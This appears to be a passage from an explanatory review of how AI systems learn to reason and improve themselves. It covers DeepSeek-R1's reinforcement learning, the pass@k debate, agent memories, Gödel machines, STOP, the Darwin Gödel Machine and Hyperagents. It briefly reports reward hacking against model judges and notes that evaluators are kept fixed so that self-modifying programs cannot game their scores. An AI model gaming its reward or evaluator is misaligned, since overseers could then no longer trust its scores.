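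One test was a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a share price will rise. The system could request up to 29 unreliable hints before answering, with a fixed deduction from its score for each hint. It won 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. This problem is small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. The learned rule scored at most 5.19% below that policy, whatever the deduction per hint, and beat the one-step rule by 20.3% on average.

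The system learned only a few weights, because the researchers had already chosen which quantities to mix. Chen and colleagues left more to be learned. They used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network that could choose outward actions, such as taking a snack, or mental actions, which send queries to a separate module called the information generator. The module returns useful information, such as a memory or the result of a simulated move, and each query carries a small penalty. After ten million or more practice episodes, the researchers froze the network's weights, so it could respond to a new problem only through changes in its activity.

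In the simplest task, the network chose between two or three snacks whose values were hidden. Each look at a snack gave it a noisy reading of that snack's value. Looking again at the same snack carried a small penalty, and switching to another carried a penalty 24 times as large. Earlier research had shown that an optimal chooser looks more at snacks whose values are uncertain and, when there are three, soon stops looking at the worst. The network learned to do both. The researchers could also read from the network's activity, almost perfectly, the estimates and degrees of certainty that the optimal model calculates explicitly.

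The second task was to plan a route through a branching map of 11 places, each of which added or subtracted points. The network checked promising routes first, especially when each check carried a larger penalty. But it often went back to places it had already checked, which an optimal planner with a perfect memory of the map would not do. Finding a good place also raised its estimate of the step leading there, but finding a bad place didn't lower it, even when an exact calculation would have. This had surprisingly little effect on its choices.

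In another task, the network had to accept or reject an offer whose value depended on a series of objects. It learned to go through them in order, and 97% of its queries were for the next object in the series. The researchers helped it by penalising queries about objects outside the series for the first quarter of training.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of the network with optimal models is mostly about patterns of behaviour. Unlike Callaway and colleagues' test, it doesn't measure how much reward was lost. Together the two papers are good evidence that a system can learn to control its own thinking, at least on small problems. The information generator stayed the same throughout, so the network got better at choosing among the thoughts available to it but never acquired a new kind of thought.

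Chen and colleagues regard this as a form of meta-learning. When the network deliberates, it learns about the decision from information its own queries produce. The inner loop is a single episode of thinking, and the outer loop is the training that made the network good at it.

### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

A language model can do much of its thinking in a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before giving an answer. Developers can improve this reasoning by rewarding the model when its final answer is right.

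*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models trained in this way. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and had no worked examples of good reasoning to copy. Its training repeated these steps:

1. The model gets a question, usually in maths, coding or logic, along with an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer. It makes 16 separate attempts.
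2. A program marks each attempt by comparing the answer with the known solution, or by running the model's code on a set of tests. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. There is also a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but nobody marks the reasoning itself.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the whole group:

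   advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change so that the model doesn't lurch in a new direction.

Each update used 32 questions, and there were 10,400 updates, which makes about 5.3 million attempts in all.

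The formula for the advantage determines what the model can learn from. Leaving aside the reward for layout, suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

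On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, the share of problems that the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average for human competitors.

The model's answers also grew longer during training, eventually reaching thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), though it got no reward for length. After 8,200 updates, the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and answer length and scores both jumped. Some of the improvement therefore came from having more tokens to think with, as well as from using them better.

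The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one example, it squared both sides of an equation twice, reached a messy expression, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation. At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reflecting on its work. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this an "aha moment", which slightly overstates it, because a model can write "wait" without catching an error. But only correct answers earned the main reward, so much of the checking probably helped.

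R1-Zero's training rewarded the benefit of thinking but, unlike the training of Chen and colleagues' network, didn't penalize longer reasoning until it reached the maximum length. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, usually writes less on easy questions than on hard ones, but it still overthinks some easy ones. In Russell and Wefald's terms, it has learned that thinking can be valuable, but its training gave it little incentive to learn when more thinking stops being worth the time.

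R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in stages that alternated between imitating examples and reinforcement learning. An early version that had learned from a few thousand readable examples scored only 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%. DeepSeek also found that rewarding the model for sticking to one language slightly reduced its performance, which suggests that the reasoning people find most readable is not quite the reasoning that works best for the model.

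All of this depends on a marking method that the model can't exploit, so the loop that worked well for maths doesn't extend easily to tasks that no simple program can mark. For open-ended tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used other models to judge the answers, and found that too much training against these judges led to reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. It therefore used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates.

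### New ability or better odds?

The jump from 15.6% to 77.9% may have happened because the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. If k is large, pass@k also counts problems that the model rarely gets right. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

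Training can raise one score and lower the other. In this invented example, a model faces just two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all. This could happen if the two problems look alike but need different methods, since making one method more likely makes the others less likely.

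Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the originals caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the maths benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, the first-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score for 256 attempts fell.

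A model given hundreds of attempts could guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning on school maths problems that the models rarely got right. The original model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning in at least one attempt. The coding results followed the same pattern, and it is very hard to pass a full set of software tests by luck.

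They also found that the original model would have been quite likely to produce the trained model's answers. This evidence is more limited because it comes from 16 answers to each of two competition problems.

The models could still learn better ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning hadn't discovered. Distillation, which here meant training a smaller model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, produced a model that beat the original at every value of k. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a partly similar account of where the ability comes from. According to an appendix, pretraining on a great deal of maths and code lets the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picks out and strengthens the good ones.

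Yue and colleagues' results are convincing for the models they tested, but it is less clear that they separate ability from reliability. As they acknowledge, a program that typed at random would solve any problem given enough attempts. They argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is realistic, which is true if something can pick out the correct answer. A programmer with good tests can use one success in a thousand, but a student in an exam can't, and nobody would say that a student who gets a problem right once in a thousand tries is able to do it.

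The distinction also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 10% of the time, it will finish the task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises this to 90%, it will finish 35% of the time. Training has only improved the odds on each step, but the model can now often do a task that was practically impossible for it before, and it seems right to call that a new ability.

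*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is the most direct reply, and argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. The formula for the advantage shows how this could work. Suppose a hard problem needs a trick that the original model uses once in a million attempts. Sixteen attempts will almost certainly all fail, so the model will learn nothing from them. But if it first practises on easier problems that reward the same trick, it may come to use the trick one time in ten. Sixteen attempts at the hard problem will then usually include at least one success for the model to learn from. The algebra program chose its exercises for much the same reason.

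Whether a model has gone beyond the original also depends on what the original had already learned. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) therefore treats reinforcement learning as one of several connected stages of training. A model that has never seen a technique in its training data has more to gain from discovering it than one that has seen it many times, but is also less likely to find it.

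Changing the reward can also produce improvement where the usual reward produces none. Yue and colleagues suggested that models might discover more if they interacted with an environment over many turns. When Lin and colleagues rewarded success across three attempts at a game, their model got much better at the unfamiliar game Mastermind, while ordinary training on single attempts made it slightly worse. This doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody gave the original model hundreds of attempts.

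Reinforcement learning can teach a system abilities it didn't have at the start. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games from scratch. Language is harder to explore because there are so many possible sentences and so few lead to a correct answer.

Yue and colleagues' conclusion is about current training, and they left open whether more training would eventually beat the original models. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and one of their coding models had gone through 832 updates, whereas R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and went through 10,400 updates. Their results are good evidence that reinforcement learning often makes existing ability more reliable while reducing variety, but weak evidence that it can't do more.

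### Written lessons, strategies and skills

A language-model agent can also learn to think better with frozen weights if its scaffold keeps something from one task to the next. Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, but weight changes are more stable and benefit more tasks.

The simplest thing to keep is a written lesson, like the reflections that LaMer's models wrote after a failure. Such notes can work better than a full record because writing them already involves some of the work of finding the mistake. In Sokoban, LaMer's agents did much better when they could read only their reflections than when they could read only their earlier moves.

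A lesson about one puzzle, such as "the box in the corner is stuck", is of little use on the next. An agent may therefore also keep a strategy memory, a collection of more general advice such as "before pushing a box, check that you can get it out again". This advice is a way of thinking, and it belongs at depth 3. General advice is more useful than a specific lesson when it is right, but it also does more damage when it is wrong. For example, the algebra program's rule about giving up on long expressions would be bad advice in trigonometry, where an expression often has to grow before it gets simpler.

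Some agents store skills as programs. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, discuss Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager keeps track of what it can do, picks a new task that seems learnable, and writes a short program to carry it out. It saves the program in a skill library for later use, and as the library grows, Voyager can take on more complicated actions. It did better than agents that followed a fixed curriculum, including one designed by an expert.

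Like Soar's chunks, a skill library lets the agent reuse the result of earlier reasoning without repeating it. But Voyager's choice of tasks probably matters at least as much as its library, because the comparison with the expert's plan was about what to learn next.

Reflection doesn't always lead to better thinking. Liu and van der Schaar also describe Generative Agents, a simulated community of characters who go to cafés, paint and socialise. From time to time, a character looks back over its experiences and draws a conclusion, for example that it has become interested in academic research, and this affects its later plans. The characters change in a believable way, but there is no score measuring whether they reason any better.

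The quality of an agent's notes is limited by how well it judges its own performance. A program marked R1-Zero's answers, but an agent that writes lessons often has to work out for itself why it failed. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that language models often misjudge which tasks they can do, and sometimes which tools they have. An agent that blames the wrong step will write a bad lesson and may follow it for a long time. Learning is easier in Minecraft because the player can check whether it has the new tool.

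### Who should manage the learning?

Most of these systems improve by following a procedure that people designed. Liu and van der Schaar think that relying on such procedures will eventually limit the systems' improvement. They argue that sustained improvement across many fields requires an agent to manage its own learning, an ability they call intrinsic metacognition.

Liu and van der Schaar explain metacognition with the example of an athlete who takes up a new sport. She knows she has good endurance but poor agility, so she plans her training around that. She tracks her progress, and when practising alone stops working, she finds a coach. In the same way, an agent would need to know its own abilities, plan what and how to learn, and evaluate whether the plan is working. Metacognition is extrinsic if people, or a fixed mechanism they have set up, make these decisions instead. Since people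 build every agent, Liu and van der Schaar base the distinction on who makes the decisions during learning.

Their example of extrinsic control is STaR, an earlier method for training language models to reason, in which the model has no control over how it is trained. The model attempts problems with known answers, and developers fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. When the model gets a problem wrong, it receives the answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.

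| System | Who chooses what to practise | Who decides how learning works | What measures progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Developers | Developers | Known answers |
| R1-Zero | Developers | Developers | A marking program |
| Voyager | The agent | Developers | The agent's count of new skills and items |

Liu and van der Schaar give two reasons why a fixed procedure may stop working. It may not suit a new field. STaR, for example, would be little help in learning fine motor skills. The agent may also outgrow the procedure. A model that learns by judging its own answers will stop improving if its ability to produce answers improves faster than its ability to judge them.

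The second problem appears in R1-Zero's training. Once the model gets all 16 attempts at a question right, it can learn nothing more from that question, so somebody has to find harder ones. This supports the view that the procedure must respond to the learner, but it doesn't show that the agent must control the procedure. A simple program could use the scores to pick questions that the model gets right about half the time. It would be extrinsic by Liu and van der Schaar's definition, since people wrote it and the agent can't change it, but it would keep adjusting as long as there were suitable questions.

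Liu and van der Schaar's best evidence is Voyager's success against the expert's plan, because it compares different ways of choosing tasks in the same game. It shows that an agent can be better than a person at deciding what to learn next. The broader comparison between STaR, Voyager and Generative Agents is much weaker evidence. One solves reasoning problems, one plays Minecraft and one simulates social life, so any difference in how long they kept improving could have many causes. Liu and van der Schaar describe their observations as preliminary and call for systematic studies.

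With intrinsic control, a language model's learning also depends on how well it judges what to learn and whether the learning is working, and that judgement may not improve along with its other skills. Thórisson and colleagues found the same difficulty with self-programming, where adding levels of control always leaves a last one that nothing revises. An agent with poor judgement could do worse managing its own learning than following a simple fixed rule.

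Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing the work between people and agents, because an agent left to itself might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want. People might set the goals and limits while the agent manages the details, or hand over more control as the agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but it makes the title's claim that truly self-improving agents "require" intrinsic metacognition harder to defend. If people can keep supplying part of the management, it is unclear how much the agent has to supply. At most, the evidence supports the claim that human management is slow and expensive, and that agents can already do some of it well.

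These systems are best at choosing what to learn. Liu and van der Schaar found few, if any, that revise how they learn as conditions change. Voyager picks its own tasks but approaches them all the same way. SEAL is a partial exception, since it sets the step size and the number of passes for its own training. Developers could extend this by giving an agent a choice of learning methods, such as saving a note, writing a program or updating its weights, and letting it find out which works best for each kind of task. This would still be bounded self-improvement, but an agent that needed a method its developers hadn't provided would have to change its own code.

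## What is unrestricted self-modification, and how close do existing systems come?

An agent that can edit its own code could write itself a new learning method. With unrestricted self-modification, it could change any part of its code. People argued about this idea for decades before anyone could build even a partial version.

### Machines that design better machines

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed people at designing machines, and that people would then never need to invent anything else.

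The first step in Good's argument is hard to fault. If people managed to design such a machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to design a better one. An intelligence explosion is less certain, because each better design might be harder to find than the last. The argument also doesn't require self-modification, since the machine could build a successor without changing its own code.

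Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described a loop that could start much sooner. He expected a successful project to begin with a primitive general intelligence whose parts already worked together, and he argued that any intelligence the system had would become a tool for building more. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, where the system making the improvements is also the one being improved. Evolution produced human intelligence without such a loop. It has no foresight, and it can't build a complicated ability until the parts have proved useful for other reasons, whereas a designer can plan several parts at once.

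Later experiments with weak language models suggest that a primitive intelligence may not be good enough for this job. Both arguments also leave open the practical problem of how a system that rewrites itself can tell a good rewrite from a bad one.

### A proof before every rewrite

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a machine that may rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

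The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, while the other searches for proofs. The machine also has a utility function, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life, and a set of axioms. These describe how its hardware works, what each action costs, which inputs count as rewards, what its designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial software.

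A rewrite happens as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates a candidate rewrite, which is a program that would change the machine's software, together with a proof about it.
2. It can extend the proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so it can't insert a false step.
3. It continues until some proof ends in a theorem of this form:

   expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the software as it is

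4. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the theorem is the value of leaving the software alone for now. That value includes every rewrite the machine would find later, because the proof searcher keeps running and may find something better.

Suppose the algebra program were a Gödel machine that earned one point per exercise and would earn 10,000 points over the rest of its lifetime if it never changed. One possible rewrite would delete the proof searcher and use the freed memory to solve exercises faster, for a total of 12,000. A greedy machine would make that rewrite. But suppose that after another day the proof searcher would find a different rewrite that brings the total to 15,000, even with the lost day. Leaving the software alone for now is then worth 15,000, so the claim that the first rewrite beats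 waiting is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. If the proof searcher would find no other useful rewrite, leaving the software alone would be worth only 10,000, and the first rewrite would be the right choice.

Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, meaning that the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that rules out a larger one. But the rewrite is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, utility function, resources and initial method of searching for proofs. The machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful if its axioms describe the world wrongly, and it will get better at the wrong thing if that is what its utility function rewards.

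The Gödel machine comes closer to unrestricted self-modification than any system people have built. It has no equivalent of Thórisson and colleagues' last program, which nothing revises, because it can replace even its proof searcher. Only its hardware is fixed. It could in principle replace its utility function too, but the change would have to be justified under the old one, so Koch's difficulty about judging a new test by an old one remains.

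### Why nobody has built a practical one

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore pass up some rewrites that would help, however much computing power it has. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this limit, because people can't do much either if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful.

People adopt most improvements without proving that they work. A programmer who suspects that a new search routine is faster will run it on some examples and keep it if it is faster. A Gödel machine has to prove that the same routine is an improvement before adopting it.

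Finding the proofs is also very slow. Searching through all possible proofs in order of size takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries out programs that write proofs, so it can reach a long proof quickly if a short program generates it. But its speed is optimal only up to a constant factor, which can be huge. The machine could reduce the delay by rewriting its proof searcher, but it would first have to use the slow one to prove the rewrite worthwhile.

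The worst problem is that the value of most changes depends on facts that nobody can write down as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a language-model agent. The change has to be tried out, even though it seems bound to help, because its effect depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on. A tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

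According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible implementation existed until powerful language-model agents appeared. These agents made self-rewriting practical by omitting the proof.

### An improver that improves itself

An early system of this kind was STOP. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called the seed improver. Given a problem, a current solution and a way to score solutions, it asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score:

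new solution = Improver(scoring function, current solution, language model)

The improver is also a piece of code, so it can be the solution that needs improving. All it takes is a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of practice tasks, which they called its meta-utility. Each round then runs the improver on itself:

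next improver = Improver(meta-utility, current improver, language model)

The practice task was to find a pattern in strings of ten bits. Each string's label depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some labels are wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on new examples rose over the first three rounds.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five tasks it had not practised on.

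| New task | Initial solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring distances in grids of strings | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit pattern with no wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

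It beat the seed improver on all five, though only slightly on the second. Because the improver works on other people's solutions, these scores measure how well it improves things, not just how well it does one task. GPT-4 also proposed some sensible search methods, including one that kept a list of the best attempts and developed them further. A very similar method was published after the model's training data ended.

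The results don't show that the new improver was better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues point out that being good at the practice tasks doesn't guarantee this. Testing this directly would have meant giving the seed improver and the new one the same improver to work on, then comparing the results.

Weaker models made the improver worse. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3%, and the average score fell from round to round. One method GPT-3.5 generated replaced pieces of text at random, with a low probability for each line. This often left a short solution unharmed, but the improver was longer and more likely to break, and a broken improver then had to write the next one. These results are evidence against Yudkowsky's suggestion that any intelligence, however primitive, is a useful tool for building more. At least for this method, there seems to be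 a threshold of model ability, which GPT-4 exceeded.

Zelikman and colleagues are careful not to call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

### An archive of coding agents

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil every later one. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them.

It starts with a single coding agent, made of Python code and a frozen language model. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

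1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate language model reads a record of the parent failing at a task and writes a proposal for one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code. This copy is the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more tasks and joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

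The formula for picking parents shows how the system balances good agents against neglected ones:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

The team ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from software projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The agents edited themselves using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since superseded. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the problems and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the starting agent scored 14.0% and the best one 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose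 less, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably because picking the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours agents that happen to suit those tasks.

The changes were ones a human engineer might make. Agents learned to view a file by line numbers and to replace specific text instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and use a language model to choose the best.

A score may rise simply because the search found better agents, or because the better agents also became better at producing new ones. Only the second is recursive. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a test to distinguish them in *Who Improves the Robot?*. An old improvement procedure and its revised version get the same starting system, experience and budget. The revision counts as a recursive gain only if it produces the better system.

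The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison runs come fairly close to this test. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so later agents could be better at solving tasks but didn't help write their successors.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
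| No archive: always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system got about 60% of its gain on each benchmark even when the original agent made every edit. Letting the improved agents do the editing added the remaining 10 or 11 percentage points. Without the archive, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot. Much of the gain therefore came from the search procedure, which people wrote and the agents could not change.

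The extra 10 or 11 points amount to only five tasks on Polyglot, but three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score was not a fluke. SWE-bench provides more direct evidence that the later agents were better editors. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. The main weakness is the unequal budgets, since the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the two main comparison runs about $10,000 each.

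The improvements transferred unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting agent. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, though it wasn't developed on that benchmark. But the agent developed on Polyglot barely beat the starting agent when the team changed the model, scoring 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues count these results as signs that the improvements are general, which is a generous reading of such small gains on Polyglot. A tool that makes up for one model's weaknesses may be of little use to another.

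Other researchers have varied the approach. Ren and colleagues describe Gödel Agent, which patches its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which makes new tools for itself while working on software problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. This is sensible because an agent can solve problems well but be bad at producing better agents.

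### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine works because self-modification is a programming task and its benchmark measures programming, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark is likely to get better at editing itself. This would not necessarily be true if the benchmark measured an unrelated skill, such as writing poetry.

The system also had a crucial fixed step, because people wrote the separate language model's instructions for diagnosing a failure and proposing a feature. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made this step editable too, by letting the program's improver rewrite itself as well as the part that solves tasks. The improver's initial instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

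On Polyglot, Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, going from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The more interesting tests were outside programming. In one, the program predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that would get the robot's body as high as possible. These are median scores from five runs, on tasks held back from the search:

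| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents usually found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often found rewards that only made it stand tall. But the differences between their scores were not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that Hyperagents made for itself the adaptations that engineers had to make to the older system.

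The zeros in the first column make the progress look larger than it was. The starting program scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, whereas random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. Learning the format therefore accounts for much of the rise to 0.710.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured the improver itself. They took improvers from the runs on papers and robots and had them work on a new subject, the grading of solutions to Olympiad maths problems. Each improver had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and could not change itself during the test. Its score was how much its best new grader improved on the starting one. In a version of the paper dated November 2026, they also separated the improver from the rest of the program.

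| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in maths grading |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a self-modifying system can get better at improving. It nearly meets Zhou and colleagues' standard, because the old and new improvers started from the same grader and had the same number of attempts. The subject was also new, so the improver can't have succeeded by remembering how to grade maths. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in a similar test.

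The same formatting problem arises here. The starting grader scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and the original improver usually failed to fix this in 50 attempts. Some of the 0.620 must come from fixing the format, but the experiment doesn't show how much. The best graders did reach 0.630, not far below the 0.670 of a grader designed by people.

The program's own additions help explain why its skill transferred, since none of them is specific to papers or robots. It had written code to record every version's score and show whether recent changes were helping. It also kept notes. In one, it wrote that version 55 got 63% of its paper decisions right but was too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced but less accurate, and it suggested combining the two. When a later version accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the program noted that it had overcorrected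 and drew up stricter rules. Other agents use strategy memories for a similar purpose, but this program wrote the memory system as well as the notes.

The advantage faded over a longer run. When the improvers could change themselves and had 200 attempts, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience saved time but may not have led to a better final result. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

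### Rewriting the model and the learning rule

STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents all leave the language model unchanged, though most of an agent's ability comes from it. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, which can change the model's weights and even its architecture, as well as produce new training data and edit its own scaffold. One controller decides the order of these changes and revises how the system proposes them. Another revises the rule for choosing the order. The model being improved plays every role, so the system can't be drawing on a stronger model's ability.

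Changing several parts together may help. Tan and colleagues mention SIA, a system that updates both its scaffold and its weights, whose developers report that this works better than changing the scaffold alone. A combined system can also move a skill between the scaffold and the weights. For example, it might add a tool to the scaffold, train the model until it no longer needs the tool, and then remove the tool to free up space in the model's input.

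*MMLA-RSI* (Zou and Donz, 2026) describes a design for changing the learning rule itself. In one version, the current rule trains a model that proposes the next rule. If the new rule passes an independent evaluation, it replaces the current one and trains the model that will propose the rule after it. However, the rules can vary only within a template that people wrote, and Zou and Donz have not yet tested whether a chain of such rules keeps getting better.

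Both designs keep the evaluator out of the system's reach. Tan and colleagues' survey suggests that evaluation also determines where people can build such systems at all. Of 45 recent self-improving systems, 69% worked towards a target that a machine could check, such as software tests or an answer key. In a wider count of 55 improvement loops, 53 relied on automatic checks, simulations or reproducing a published result. Only one, a narrow task in law, relied on expert judgement. Across the subjects the survey compared, ease of checking predicted the number of loops better than the models' ability in the subject did.

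The same difficulty is worse for robots, because every test takes time and may break something. Zhou and colleagues found no robot in the literature that met their full definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires gains across several tasks.

### What each system can and cannot rewrite

No working system described here can replace the test used to evaluate it. Hyperagents comes closest to controlling its own selection, because in preliminary experiments it could edit the rule for choosing parents. The evaluator stayed fixed, partly to stop the program from gaming its score. Zhang and colleagues note that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware and the objective. Existing systems differ in where that boundary lies and in how well their developers have checked that higher scores reflect a greater ability to make improvements.

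| System | What it may rewrite | What stays fixed | Evidence that it improves at improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including the proof searcher | Hardware; the original axioms and utility function govern the first rewrite | None, because it is a mathematical design |
| STOP | The improver | Language model, meta-utility, limits on computation | Direct: the new improver beat the seed improver on five new tasks, but nobody compared them at improving improvers |
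| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its tools and workflow | Language model, step that proposes features, archive and parent-selection rules, benchmarks | Indirect: higher task scores and more working children than when the original agent made every edit |
| Hyperagents | The task-solving part and the improver | Language model, evaluator, task data, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, parent-selection rule | Direct: its improvers did much better than the original in a new subject, but without evidence of acceleration |

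## Does a fixed architecture put a ceiling on improvement?

Every working system, even Hyperagents, keeps some part fixed, so if a fixed part were enough to limit improvement, all of them would be limited. But people disagree about which parts of a system count as its architecture, and a part that never changes may still be able to run new methods of learning.

### The same process as code and as content

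Goertzel compares two systems in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*. System B has ten cognitive processes that its designers built in. System A has only a simple operating system on which programs can run and adapt to one another, and somebody loads it with ten programs that do the same jobs as B's processes. If the same improvement occurs in one of the ten in each system, B has modified its own infrastructure but A has merely learned something.

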